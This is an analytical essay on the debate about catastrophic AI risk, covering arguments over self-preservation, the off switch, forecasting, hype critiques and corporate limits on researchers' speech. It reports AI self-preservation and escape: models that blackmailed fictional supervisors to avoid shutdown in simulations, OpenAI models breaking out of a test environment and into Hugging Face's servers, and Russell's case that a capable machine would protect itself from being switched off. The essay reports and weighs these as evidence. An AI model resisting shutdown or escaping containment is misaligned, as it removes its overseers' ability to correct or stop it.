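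Some newer evidence counts against LeCun's claim that AI will have no self-preservation unless people build it in. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports that models in controlled simulations tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. LeCun could reply that a staged test is weak evidence about ordinary use, or that the models picked up the behaviour from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. But if they did pick it up from human writing, training can produce something like a survival drive without anyone deciding to include one.

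### Understanding harm and caring about it

Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals and yet not understand the trouble it was causing. A machine that can outwit people must know a lot about them, so it would know that they object.

Russell agrees that the machine might know this, but he doesn't think the knowledge would stop it. If its objective leaves out something people value, the machine has no reason to avoid damaging it, even if it detects the damage. He relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver won't start avoiding addresses divisible by 17. People can also understand that they are causing harm and carry on, and in the online debate Bengio gave the example of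 companies that lie to sell cigarettes.

Brooks's argument gives some reason to worry less about one kind of accident, in which a machine takes an instruction absurdly literally. A system that understands people well should realise that someone who asks for coffee does not want it regardless of the consequences. But whether the system acts on that understanding depends on what its makers trained it to do, and Brooks gives no reason to think that understanding alone is enough.

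### Luddites, calculators and the off switch

Etzioni's comparison with the weavers treats fear of AI as fear of the unknown. Russell responds by naming Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good, who all raised concerns about AI and could not be called ignorant of it. Their examples refute the charge of ignorance, though they don't show that the concerns were right.

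Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell replies that people may lose those benefits if they don't deal with the risks. He points to nuclear power, saying that the world added capacity about a tenth as fast in the two decades after 1990 as in the years just before the Chernobyl accident. The accident contributed to this slowdown, but so did building costs.

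Etzioni makes a better argument in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He says that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A calculator is very good at arithmetic but never starts a calculation by itself, and he thought it just as unlikely that AI would begin acting for its own purposes. Russell lists a cruder version, that calculators never took over the world, among the arguments that hardly merit refutation. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, but it is reassuring only as long as nobody builds systems that have both, and companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

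According to Russell, the most common response among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off". In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni repeated Brooks's advice that anyone afraid of the Terminator should close the door. Russell thinks a superintelligent machine would have foreseen the off switch and protected itself. He compares the plan to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by putting stones on the right squares, which is easy to say but doesn't help against a better player.

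LeCun also argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. If a machine did go wrong, he said, people could build another that specialised in stopping it. The defending machine would win because "specialized machines always beat general ones". He gave no evidence for this rule, and Bengio noted that the defending machines would carry weapons and might also have badly specified objectives.

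Russell's reply to the off-switch argument assumes a machine that can outthink its owners, so it doesn't apply to weaker systems, which people can switch off if they want to. Sometimes they don't want to, and that problem can arise even with a simple machine. In the online debate, Russell said that nobody could switch off Facebook's system because it belonged to a large company designed to maximise profit.

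### The early promises

The builders' caution also stems partly from failed forecasts, including Herbert Simon's of 1960. Melanie Mitchell cites Claude Shannon, who predicted in 1961 that something close to the robot of science fiction would emerge within ten or fifteen years, and Minsky, who expected later in the 1960s that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. These were leaders of the field, so their failures gave later researchers a reason for caution unrelated to loyalty.

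Brooks supports this argument with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of MIRI. They analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts did no better than anyone else, and people in every period tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. "To me that says that no one knows," Brooks wrote, "they just guess."

But if nobody knows, that includes Brooks, who says in the same article that AI capable of malevolence will most likely take centuries. The study casts as much doubt on that forecast as on Simon's. It can also make optimists look worse than they are compared with people who predict later dates. A forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 1980 had already failed by 2014, while one made in 1960 for the year 2100 can't be tested yet.

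Experts have also been too pessimistic about technical progress. Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People tell this story because Rutherford was wrong, and they forget the many times eminent scientists correctly dismissed an idea. Still, his mistake and the failed promises in AI both suggest that eminence does not make someone good at predicting when a technology will arrive.

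### Can builders forecast their own field?

Ng knew the software of 2015 well. He told Splinter that programs translating between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded, reasonably, that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. But his estimate of hundreds of years also depended on how soon somebody would find those algorithms, and building products for Baidu gave him no special insight into that.

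Knowledge of a system's limits also goes out of date. In 2014 Etzioni supported his case by saying that the best programs couldn't read elementary school textbooks or pass a fourth-grade science test. This was a fair description at the time, but it was a poor guide to how long those limits would last.

In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter by surveying the people who, according to his article's subtitle, "should really know". He asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, senior researchers whom the association has honoured, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni counted anything beyond 25 years as over the foreseeable horizon, and concluded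 that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had not asked the Fellows whether they saw one. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and was surprised that Etzioni counted him among those who were not worried.

Later evidence suggests that experts now tend to expect too little progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reported that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel includes computer scientists and staff of AI companies, but also economists and policy specialists, so the median can't show whether the people who build the systems did better or worse than the rest.

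A sceptic could also object that test scores are a poor measure of what AI systems can do. Brooks (2015) warned in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* that people misjudge both the promise and the danger of AI when they take a good performance for a general ability. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do much else that a doctor does, but a program that passes it may not. The experts may therefore have been right about what the systems can do in the world, even if they were wrong about test scores. That is possible, but it gives up part of the original claim, that people close to the technology could tell how far it was likely to go.

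In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the American government to support tools for slowing development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Stephanie Chan, who writes that the speed of progress has surprised her every few months in recent years, however often she updates her predictions. The signatories are not a representative sample of their colleagues, but their signatures make it hard to argue that fear of AI comes from people who don't know the technology.

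### What the sceptics say now

Ng has not changed his conclusion. In September 2026, after a new round of warnings from researchers and executives, he called the fear of extinction "much more science fiction than science" (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*). He accepted that AI brings real risks, including cybersecurity risks, and wanted the industry to treat them as practical engineering problems and improve its testing and safeguards. In 2015 he had said he didn't know how to do productive work on dangerous AI, but many AI safety researchers do some of the work he recommended in 2026, such as improving testing.

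LeCun, who has since left Meta, Facebook's parent company, still thinks current systems won't reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling large language models "not a viable path" to it. He may be right about language models, but that would not rule out other designs. In the 2019 debate he had said that without even the beginning of a design, people were arguing about the sex of angels. He is most concerned that secrecy about AI for the sake of safety would let a few companies control what everybody reads and hears, a point he makes in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* and in a quotation published by TVW.

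Others who once held views close to LeCun's have changed their minds. In 2019 Bengio told him that both of them were describing something different from the Terminator scenarios in the media, and that machines beyond human control were not imminent. By 2023 Bengio was warning the public about such machines. Meta's current AI chief, Alexandr Wang, now says that people could lose control of machines that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang is an executive and is not an example of someone who abandoned LeCun's view, but the two men have evidently reached different judgements despite both having built AI at Meta.

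Etzioni has moved a little toward the other side, or at least now agrees with it on more. He was already proposing rules for AI in 2017, in a newspaper article that Brooks (2017) praised for resisting "hysteria" about an existential threat. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whom the title calls a "doomer". They agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. They disagreed about whether that summer's breakout of OpenAI's models from a test environment was rogue AI or human error. Human error fits the view that machines have no purposes of their own, but it fits less well with LeCun's argument, which relies on the people who build powerful machines being too competent to leave out the brakes.

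## The view that talk of catastrophe serves the people building AI

Some critics say heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction because talk of catastrophe is good for business.

Critics who hold this view argue that AI builders exaggerate a distant danger and profit from doing so. Warning that a machine could end the world also advertises how powerful it is, which attracts investors and talented graduates. Frightened legislators may pass rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The critics also say that discussion of extinction draws attention away from the workers and job applicants whom AI is already harming.

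Parts of this complaint predate the statement. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing issues. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

### Boosters and doomers

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in training AI systems, yet four researchers accused its writers of promoting AI. The four, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited. They replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded after her disputed departure from Google. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals,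 such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell also said that the letter's account of AI benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute.

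Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They distinguish AI boosters, who promise paradise, from AI doomers, who predict catastrophe, and explained in an interview with KQED why they see the two as flip sides of the same coin. According to a review in Scroll.in, both groups have a nearly religious faith in what the technology can do, and while that faith dominates the debate, technology companies keep control of how AI develops. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt published by Literary Hub, traces the hype to the field's founders, who courted the American defence establishment with huge claims and little evidence. Bender and Hanna think today's boosters do the same, now mainly to raise their companies' market value.

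History supports the critics' view of the boosters, since Herbert Simon and others did promise far too much. It is less clear that the doomers belong in the same group. An oil company and a climate campaigner may both expect the world to burn a lot of oil, but they want different things to happen.

The charge of hype also depends on how capable the systems are. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Two months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, so some of the claims now have substance. Bender could reply that a break-in at a real company is a present harm, which is the kind of harm she had been asking people to pay attention to.

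### Eugenics and the promise of utopia

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* in which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further. They attribute the desire of so many companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any mental task, to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, and longtermists give great weight to the welfare of people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics, whose followers hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory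 attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, this movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its members talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

The article also argues, in the part of the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that an AGI can't be properly tested for safety because nobody has defined what it is for. Engineers can test a system built for a specific use because they know what it has to do and in what conditions. This argument doesn't depend on the article's claims about eugenics, and it is also a warning about AGI. Many AI safety researchers would agree that nobody yet knows how to show that such a system is safe.

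The historical argument is harder to assess. An idea can have disreputable origins and still be correct, and people in the seven movements disagree about whether anyone should build AGI at all. The accusation of using safety talk to avoid accountability applies more to a company selling a model than to a campaigner who wants the company to stop.

### Heaven, hell and the machine

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared the promises in roboticists' popular writing with those of early Christian apocalypses, in which God overthrows the oppressors, creates a perfect new world and resurrects the righteous in glorified bodies. In the technological version, evolution or the progress of machines takes God's place, and people escape death by means other than resurrection. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted that people who upload their brains to the cloud will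 be funnier, sexier and better at music. Predictions like this promise salvation, so they are evidence that enthusiasts exaggerate AI's power, but not that they exaggerate its dangers.

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both hopes and fears about AI. She attended a transhumanist conference at a British university in 2016, while AlphaGo was defeating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most of the 50 or 60 people there were young white men studying philosophy or science. One speaker told them they had an ethical duty to use technology to phase out suffering, and that writing journal articles was not enough. In a session for newcomers, Singler suggested the group's search for an ultimate good sounded like talk about God, and those present strongly denied it.

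She found fear on LessWrong, a discussion forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a benevolent superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but not helped create it. It might even punish people who had died before it existed, if it could simulate their minds. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and he banned the subject.

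Others accused the forum of using Roko's idea to raise money for AI research. Frightened readers could have donated to organisations such as MIRI, with which Yudkowsky is involved. But if he had wanted to use their fear to raise money, he would hardly have banned discussion of the idea.

Singler concludes that both the hopeful and the frightened are responding to anxiety about the present world. Like older prophets, they combine a prediction with moral criticism and a call to action. She describes what the talk does for people, which doesn't settle whether the predictions are right, since climate scientists also predict disaster and ask people to change. She observed students and members of an open forum, so her fieldwork is only indirect evidence about people who design AI for a living.

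### How the safety community pays for and spreads its ideas

The AI safety community has more money and influence than Singler's students had. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, began studying it in 2022 and published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research and prize competitions. They started with grants from the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried supported effective altruism and longtermism. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt in 2022, but the community had other donors and kept growing.

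Ahmed and her colleagues use an imaginary student to show how people enter the community. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. The discussions persuade her to make AI risk her career, so she takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety research on the same forums. The community thus trains its own researchers and provides the audience for their work, and its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

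On the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that money for AI safety work comes from philanthropies with hundreds of millions of dollars, individual technology billionaires, and a $20 million pool of National Science Foundation grants that the AI safety community helped create. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which came out of effective altruism, recommended work on AI risk because the problem was important, tractable and neglected. Ahmed says it is no longer neglected. People who warn about AI can also be well paid by the companies that build it. The 80,000 Hours job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ahmed mentioned that someone working on alignment at Anthropic might earn $400,000.

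Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the community combines its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand its culture before they can evaluate those claims. Its members feel great urgency and build very quickly on unreviewed research that others post on the forums. Much of the work is voluntary. Ahmed complained on the podcast that the field's leading figures never have to say what the world would lose if they were wrong. She also thinks members take the spread of AI for granted and rarely ask where people could do without it.

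Some of these norms developed because of how other researchers had treated the subject. Ahmed found that many people came to the community to discuss AI risk seriously and without stigma. But pluralistic ignorance could now work in the opposite direction on the forums, where people who doubt the danger may keep quiet, making the group look more worried than it is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder version of the criticism, suggesting that safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its burdens by building an intellectual world of their own.

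### Do they mean it?

Critics often conflate three claims: that people who warn of catastrophe don't believe what they say, that they benefit from saying it, and that they divert attention from other harms. Any of these can be true without the others. An executive might sincerely fear her own product and attract investors by saying so, without making anyone less concerned about biased hiring software. A retired professor might gain nothing from his warnings but still draw press coverage away from that software.

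Ahmed's research counts against the first claim. She told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest", though some did not identify as effective altruists or longtermists. Interviewees can mislead an interviewer, but Ahmed is a critic of the field and had no reason to flatter them.

Bender and Hanna argue that people who warn of AI catastrophe are insincere, or at least confused. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they write that people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" should be doing all they can to cut carbon emissions, but that there is instead a rush to build larger models that consume more energy. However, someone may sincerely think that AI is a more urgent threat than climate change, just as someone who works on malaria may sincerely care about cancer. The people rushing to build larger models are also often different from those who want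 them to stop. The argument works best against executives who both warn about AI and build it, and the pauses that some companies announced in 2026 are better evidence about those executives' sincerity than their views on climate.

People in the safety community reply that many of them gave warnings before they had anything to sell. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that Norbert Wiener was writing about "the dominance of the machine" in 1960. Yudkowsky and others were building a community around the danger in the early 2000s. This history is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that companies repeating it today do so for Wiener's reasons.

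They also point to academics with no company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Goudarzi lists as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, signed the statement on extinction. Alarm about a field attracts grants and students to it, but a retired professor with Hinton's reputation needs neither. If people like him give the same warning as the executives, commercial interest can't fully explain it.

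The critics have also applied the charge to people even further from the industry. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticise Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the existential threat of AI. Sanders has spent his career attacking large corporations, so he is unlikely to want to promote AI companies. Critics could say that he has been taken in, but then they would no longer be explaining his warning by his interests.

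### Who benefits?

Some warnings do help sell the product. If a company announces that its new model finds security holes better than any human expert, a bank may be alarmed enough to buy access. A warning that the model could kill everyone is less clearly good for business. It might impress an investor who wants to own part of something momentous, but it might also frighten customers and persuade politicians to shut the company down.

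Companies may also gain from the rules that follow a warning. De (2026), in a study of how companies talk about safety, describes this talk as a strategy that those with enough resources can use to steer public understanding and regulation. Suppose a government, alarmed about catastrophe, requires every developer to pay $5 million for a safety evaluation. A company with revenue of $10 billion can easily pay this, while a start-up with $3 million in the bank will have to close. The rule protects the large company from competition even if the evaluation makes AI safer. But an exemption for small developers would remove most of the advantage.

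Ahmed, by contrast, says the companies argue for regulating themselves, for example by paying people to attack a model with malicious prompts and then teaching it to refuse them. An executive can say that the danger is serious and that only people with the company's expertise can manage it, which would benefit the company even without any law.

Ahmed also mentions that the people who want to halt AI until there are proper safeguards are "not particularly well funded", which complicates the charge. If donors simply rewarded alarm, the most alarmed people should have the most money. Donors may instead prefer people who think the danger is serious enough to need research but not so serious that development should stop, a preference that would suit AI companies. Or they may have judged that research is more likely to help than a campaign for a halt. Ahmed's remark isn't enough to tell which explanation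 is right.

### Does the talk divert attention?

*Big bang, low bar* reports that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". The editors were assuming that concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in 2024 with three online survey experiments, for which they recruited 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. All of them lived in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain.

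One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

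The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. Their readers rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Their ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right. The increase in the third experiment was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

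One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the larger third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from their figures puts the true effect in that experiment between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. Reading about existential risk is therefore unlikely to distract people much from immediate harms, but it could still distract them slightly.

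Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. In the third experiment, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes Hoes and Gilardi's study to show that the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from other AI risks "simply is not true". This is too strong, because the participants read five headlines in one sitting, while the critics are worried about years of news coverage. People taking a survey can also rate every risk highly, from extinction to bias, but legislators have limited time to pass laws, and a research council that funds one project has to turn down another. Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, so their results can't show whether talk of catastrophe diverts officials or funders.

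Ahmed thinks talk of catastrophe diverts officials' attention. Her example is the executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, which invoked the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to regulate powerful AI. She says work on dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons took energy away from more practical ways of regulating AI in everyday life. This is plausible, since officials' time is limited, but the order also had sections on civil rights and workers. Without the alarm about catastrophe, there might have been a better order on everyday harms, or no order at all. A better test would be to count the hearings, laws and grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

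Some campaigners for AI regulation have reasons to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the message relates to their lives. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. The paper is a preprint, and their organisations want an engaged public, which gives them a reason to look for messages that work. If they are right, a company that wanted to avoid regulation might benefit from talking about extinction, since voters would be less likely to act on it than on a threat to their jobs.

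## The view that employers and publication rules decide what is said

On this view, what researchers say about risk depends less on their beliefs than on who approves their papers, pays their salaries and promotes them. The head of an AI company can warn publicly about extinction while the company keeps one of its own researchers from publishing a paper on the flaws in its products. Neither the warning nor the decision to block the paper would show what people at the company privately think.

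This view is older than today's AI companies. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites Rob Kling's work on computing and society, which described how employers' power can keep programmers from discussing ethical problems in the products they build.

### Review before publication

In 2020 Google began to review its scientists' papers on "sensitive topics". Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reports that the company asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. According to a longer version of the report, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), Google already checked papers for trade secrets, and now also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects,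 including face analysis, self-driving vehicles, the oil industry, China, and bias in Google's own services.

One of the three cases was a paper on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next on services such as YouTube. A draft raised concerns that these systems can spread disinformation, produce discriminatory results and contribute to political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The authors removed all references to Google products, and the published paper says instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

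Both versions could be true, since a recommender system can do either. The draft gives some evidence of what the authors thought before the company intervened, but it isn't conclusive, because authors also tone down drafts when a reviewer persuades them that they overstated something. The manager had added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

In another case, researchers found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a passage from a draft explaining that such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Other scientists could still learn from the paper how the model behaved, but a legislator reading it would not have learned that the behaviour might be illegal.

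Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute, which became public, over a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. The 2023 pause letter later cited the paper. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google says it accepted her resignation and brought the date forward. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper dwelled on possible harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them.

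Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new review, so her case is stronger evidence that Google tried to stop a paper than that it used this policy to do so. The paper still came out in March 2021, with Mitchell among its authors under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and the dispute made it famous. By then Google had also dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules.

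Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three documented requests for a kinder tone is a small number by comparison. But reporters only hear about the cases that somebody leaks. A researcher who has to consult the public relations team before starting on a topic may also pick another one, which leaves no draft to compare with a published version.

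Review before publication can also serve purposes other than protecting the company. Many machine-learning researchers say they would accept a review of some work for possible harms before it is published. The four Google researchers who complained to Reuters, including Mitchell, objected to what they saw as interference with studies of harm. Mitchell said blocking a paper would be censorship if the grounds were "not in line with high-quality peer review".

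### Papers kept from competitors

Google DeepMind tightened its own rules several years later for a different stated reason, which was to stop competitors from profiting from its research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, which produces text and images. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

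Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reposts a passage in which one researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

Holding back a clever technique for six months is weak evidence of how a company treats risk. Some AI safety researchers would even welcome the delay, because publishing such techniques helps everybody build more powerful systems. However, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. People who use or regulate a model have good reason to want that information while the model is still in use.

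DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, although publishing it might have given DeepMind a competitive advantage. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid provoking OpenAI's researchers into scrutinizing Google's models in return. If companies avoid publishing each other's flaws for this reason, the public hears less about all of them, even if no company hides anything about its own products.

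DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do science.

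If they are right, an employer that restricts publication risks losing researchers. But the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, all of which also have commercial secrets. Departures could also strengthen employers' control over publication. If the people who most want to publish leave, those who stay will object less to the next restriction.

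### Agreements not to criticise

A company can also restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, and said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and released most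 of them from the promise not to criticise.

This case supports the view better than the Google papers do, because the contract explicitly penalized speaking and nobody needs to guess at a reviewer's reasons. Such a contract also undermines the test of whether people speak differently after leaving a job. Suppose twenty people leave a laboratory in a year and eight of them are alarmed by what they saw there. If they are free to talk, perhaps four of the eight will. If all twenty have signed a secret agreement of this kind, nobody will, and outsiders won't be able to tell the laboratory from one that twenty contented people have left.

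The agreements covered any criticism of OpenAI, so they aren't evidence that the company was especially worried about people discussing risks. Companies in other industries use similar clauses to prevent any kind of embarrassment. OpenAI's agreements were unusual because they put at risk shares that people had already earned, and they applied to some of the few people who knew how the company tested its most powerful systems.

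### Protection for people who speak

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of risks, let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

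The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Most of the former employees gave their names, as did Neel Nanda, who was working at Google DeepMind. They all signed the same text, so the difference can't come from what they believed about AI. Those who still depended on OpenAI for their salaries evidently thought it was riskier to be identified.

California turned part of the letter's request into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to deal with it. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more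 than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give any employee who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who hears about an alarming test would have to rely on older laws. They don't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, as Reuters' sources at Google did. SB 53 also wouldn't help a researcher whose employer wanted a more favourable paper about recommender systems, because political polarisation isn't the kind of catastrophe the law defines.

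The attorney general has to publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year from January 2027. That will give the first official count of how often people have used the new protection. The count will be hard to interpret, because few reports could mean that laboratories are safe, that employees settle their concerns internally, or that they still don't trust the law to protect them.

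Employees have meanwhile become more willing to speak without it, as the 1,171 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. A simple version of the view, that employers silence anyone who calls the work dangerous, can't explain this. A defender could answer that OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, and that junior employees risk little by repeating what a senior colleague has said. On that interpretation, the employer's attitude still affects what employees say, and that attitude had changed.

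### The NeurIPS experiment

Outsiders can rarely study company rules properly, because they don't see the papers that companies stop. Conference rules are easier to study because they change in public and for everyone at once. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in machine learning, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering harms as well as benefits.

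The conference attached only weak incentives to the new rule. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, so it took no space from authors' results. Under the instructions, a paper could not be rejected solely because of its statement, although the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. If their work was theoretical, authors could write that a statement did not apply.

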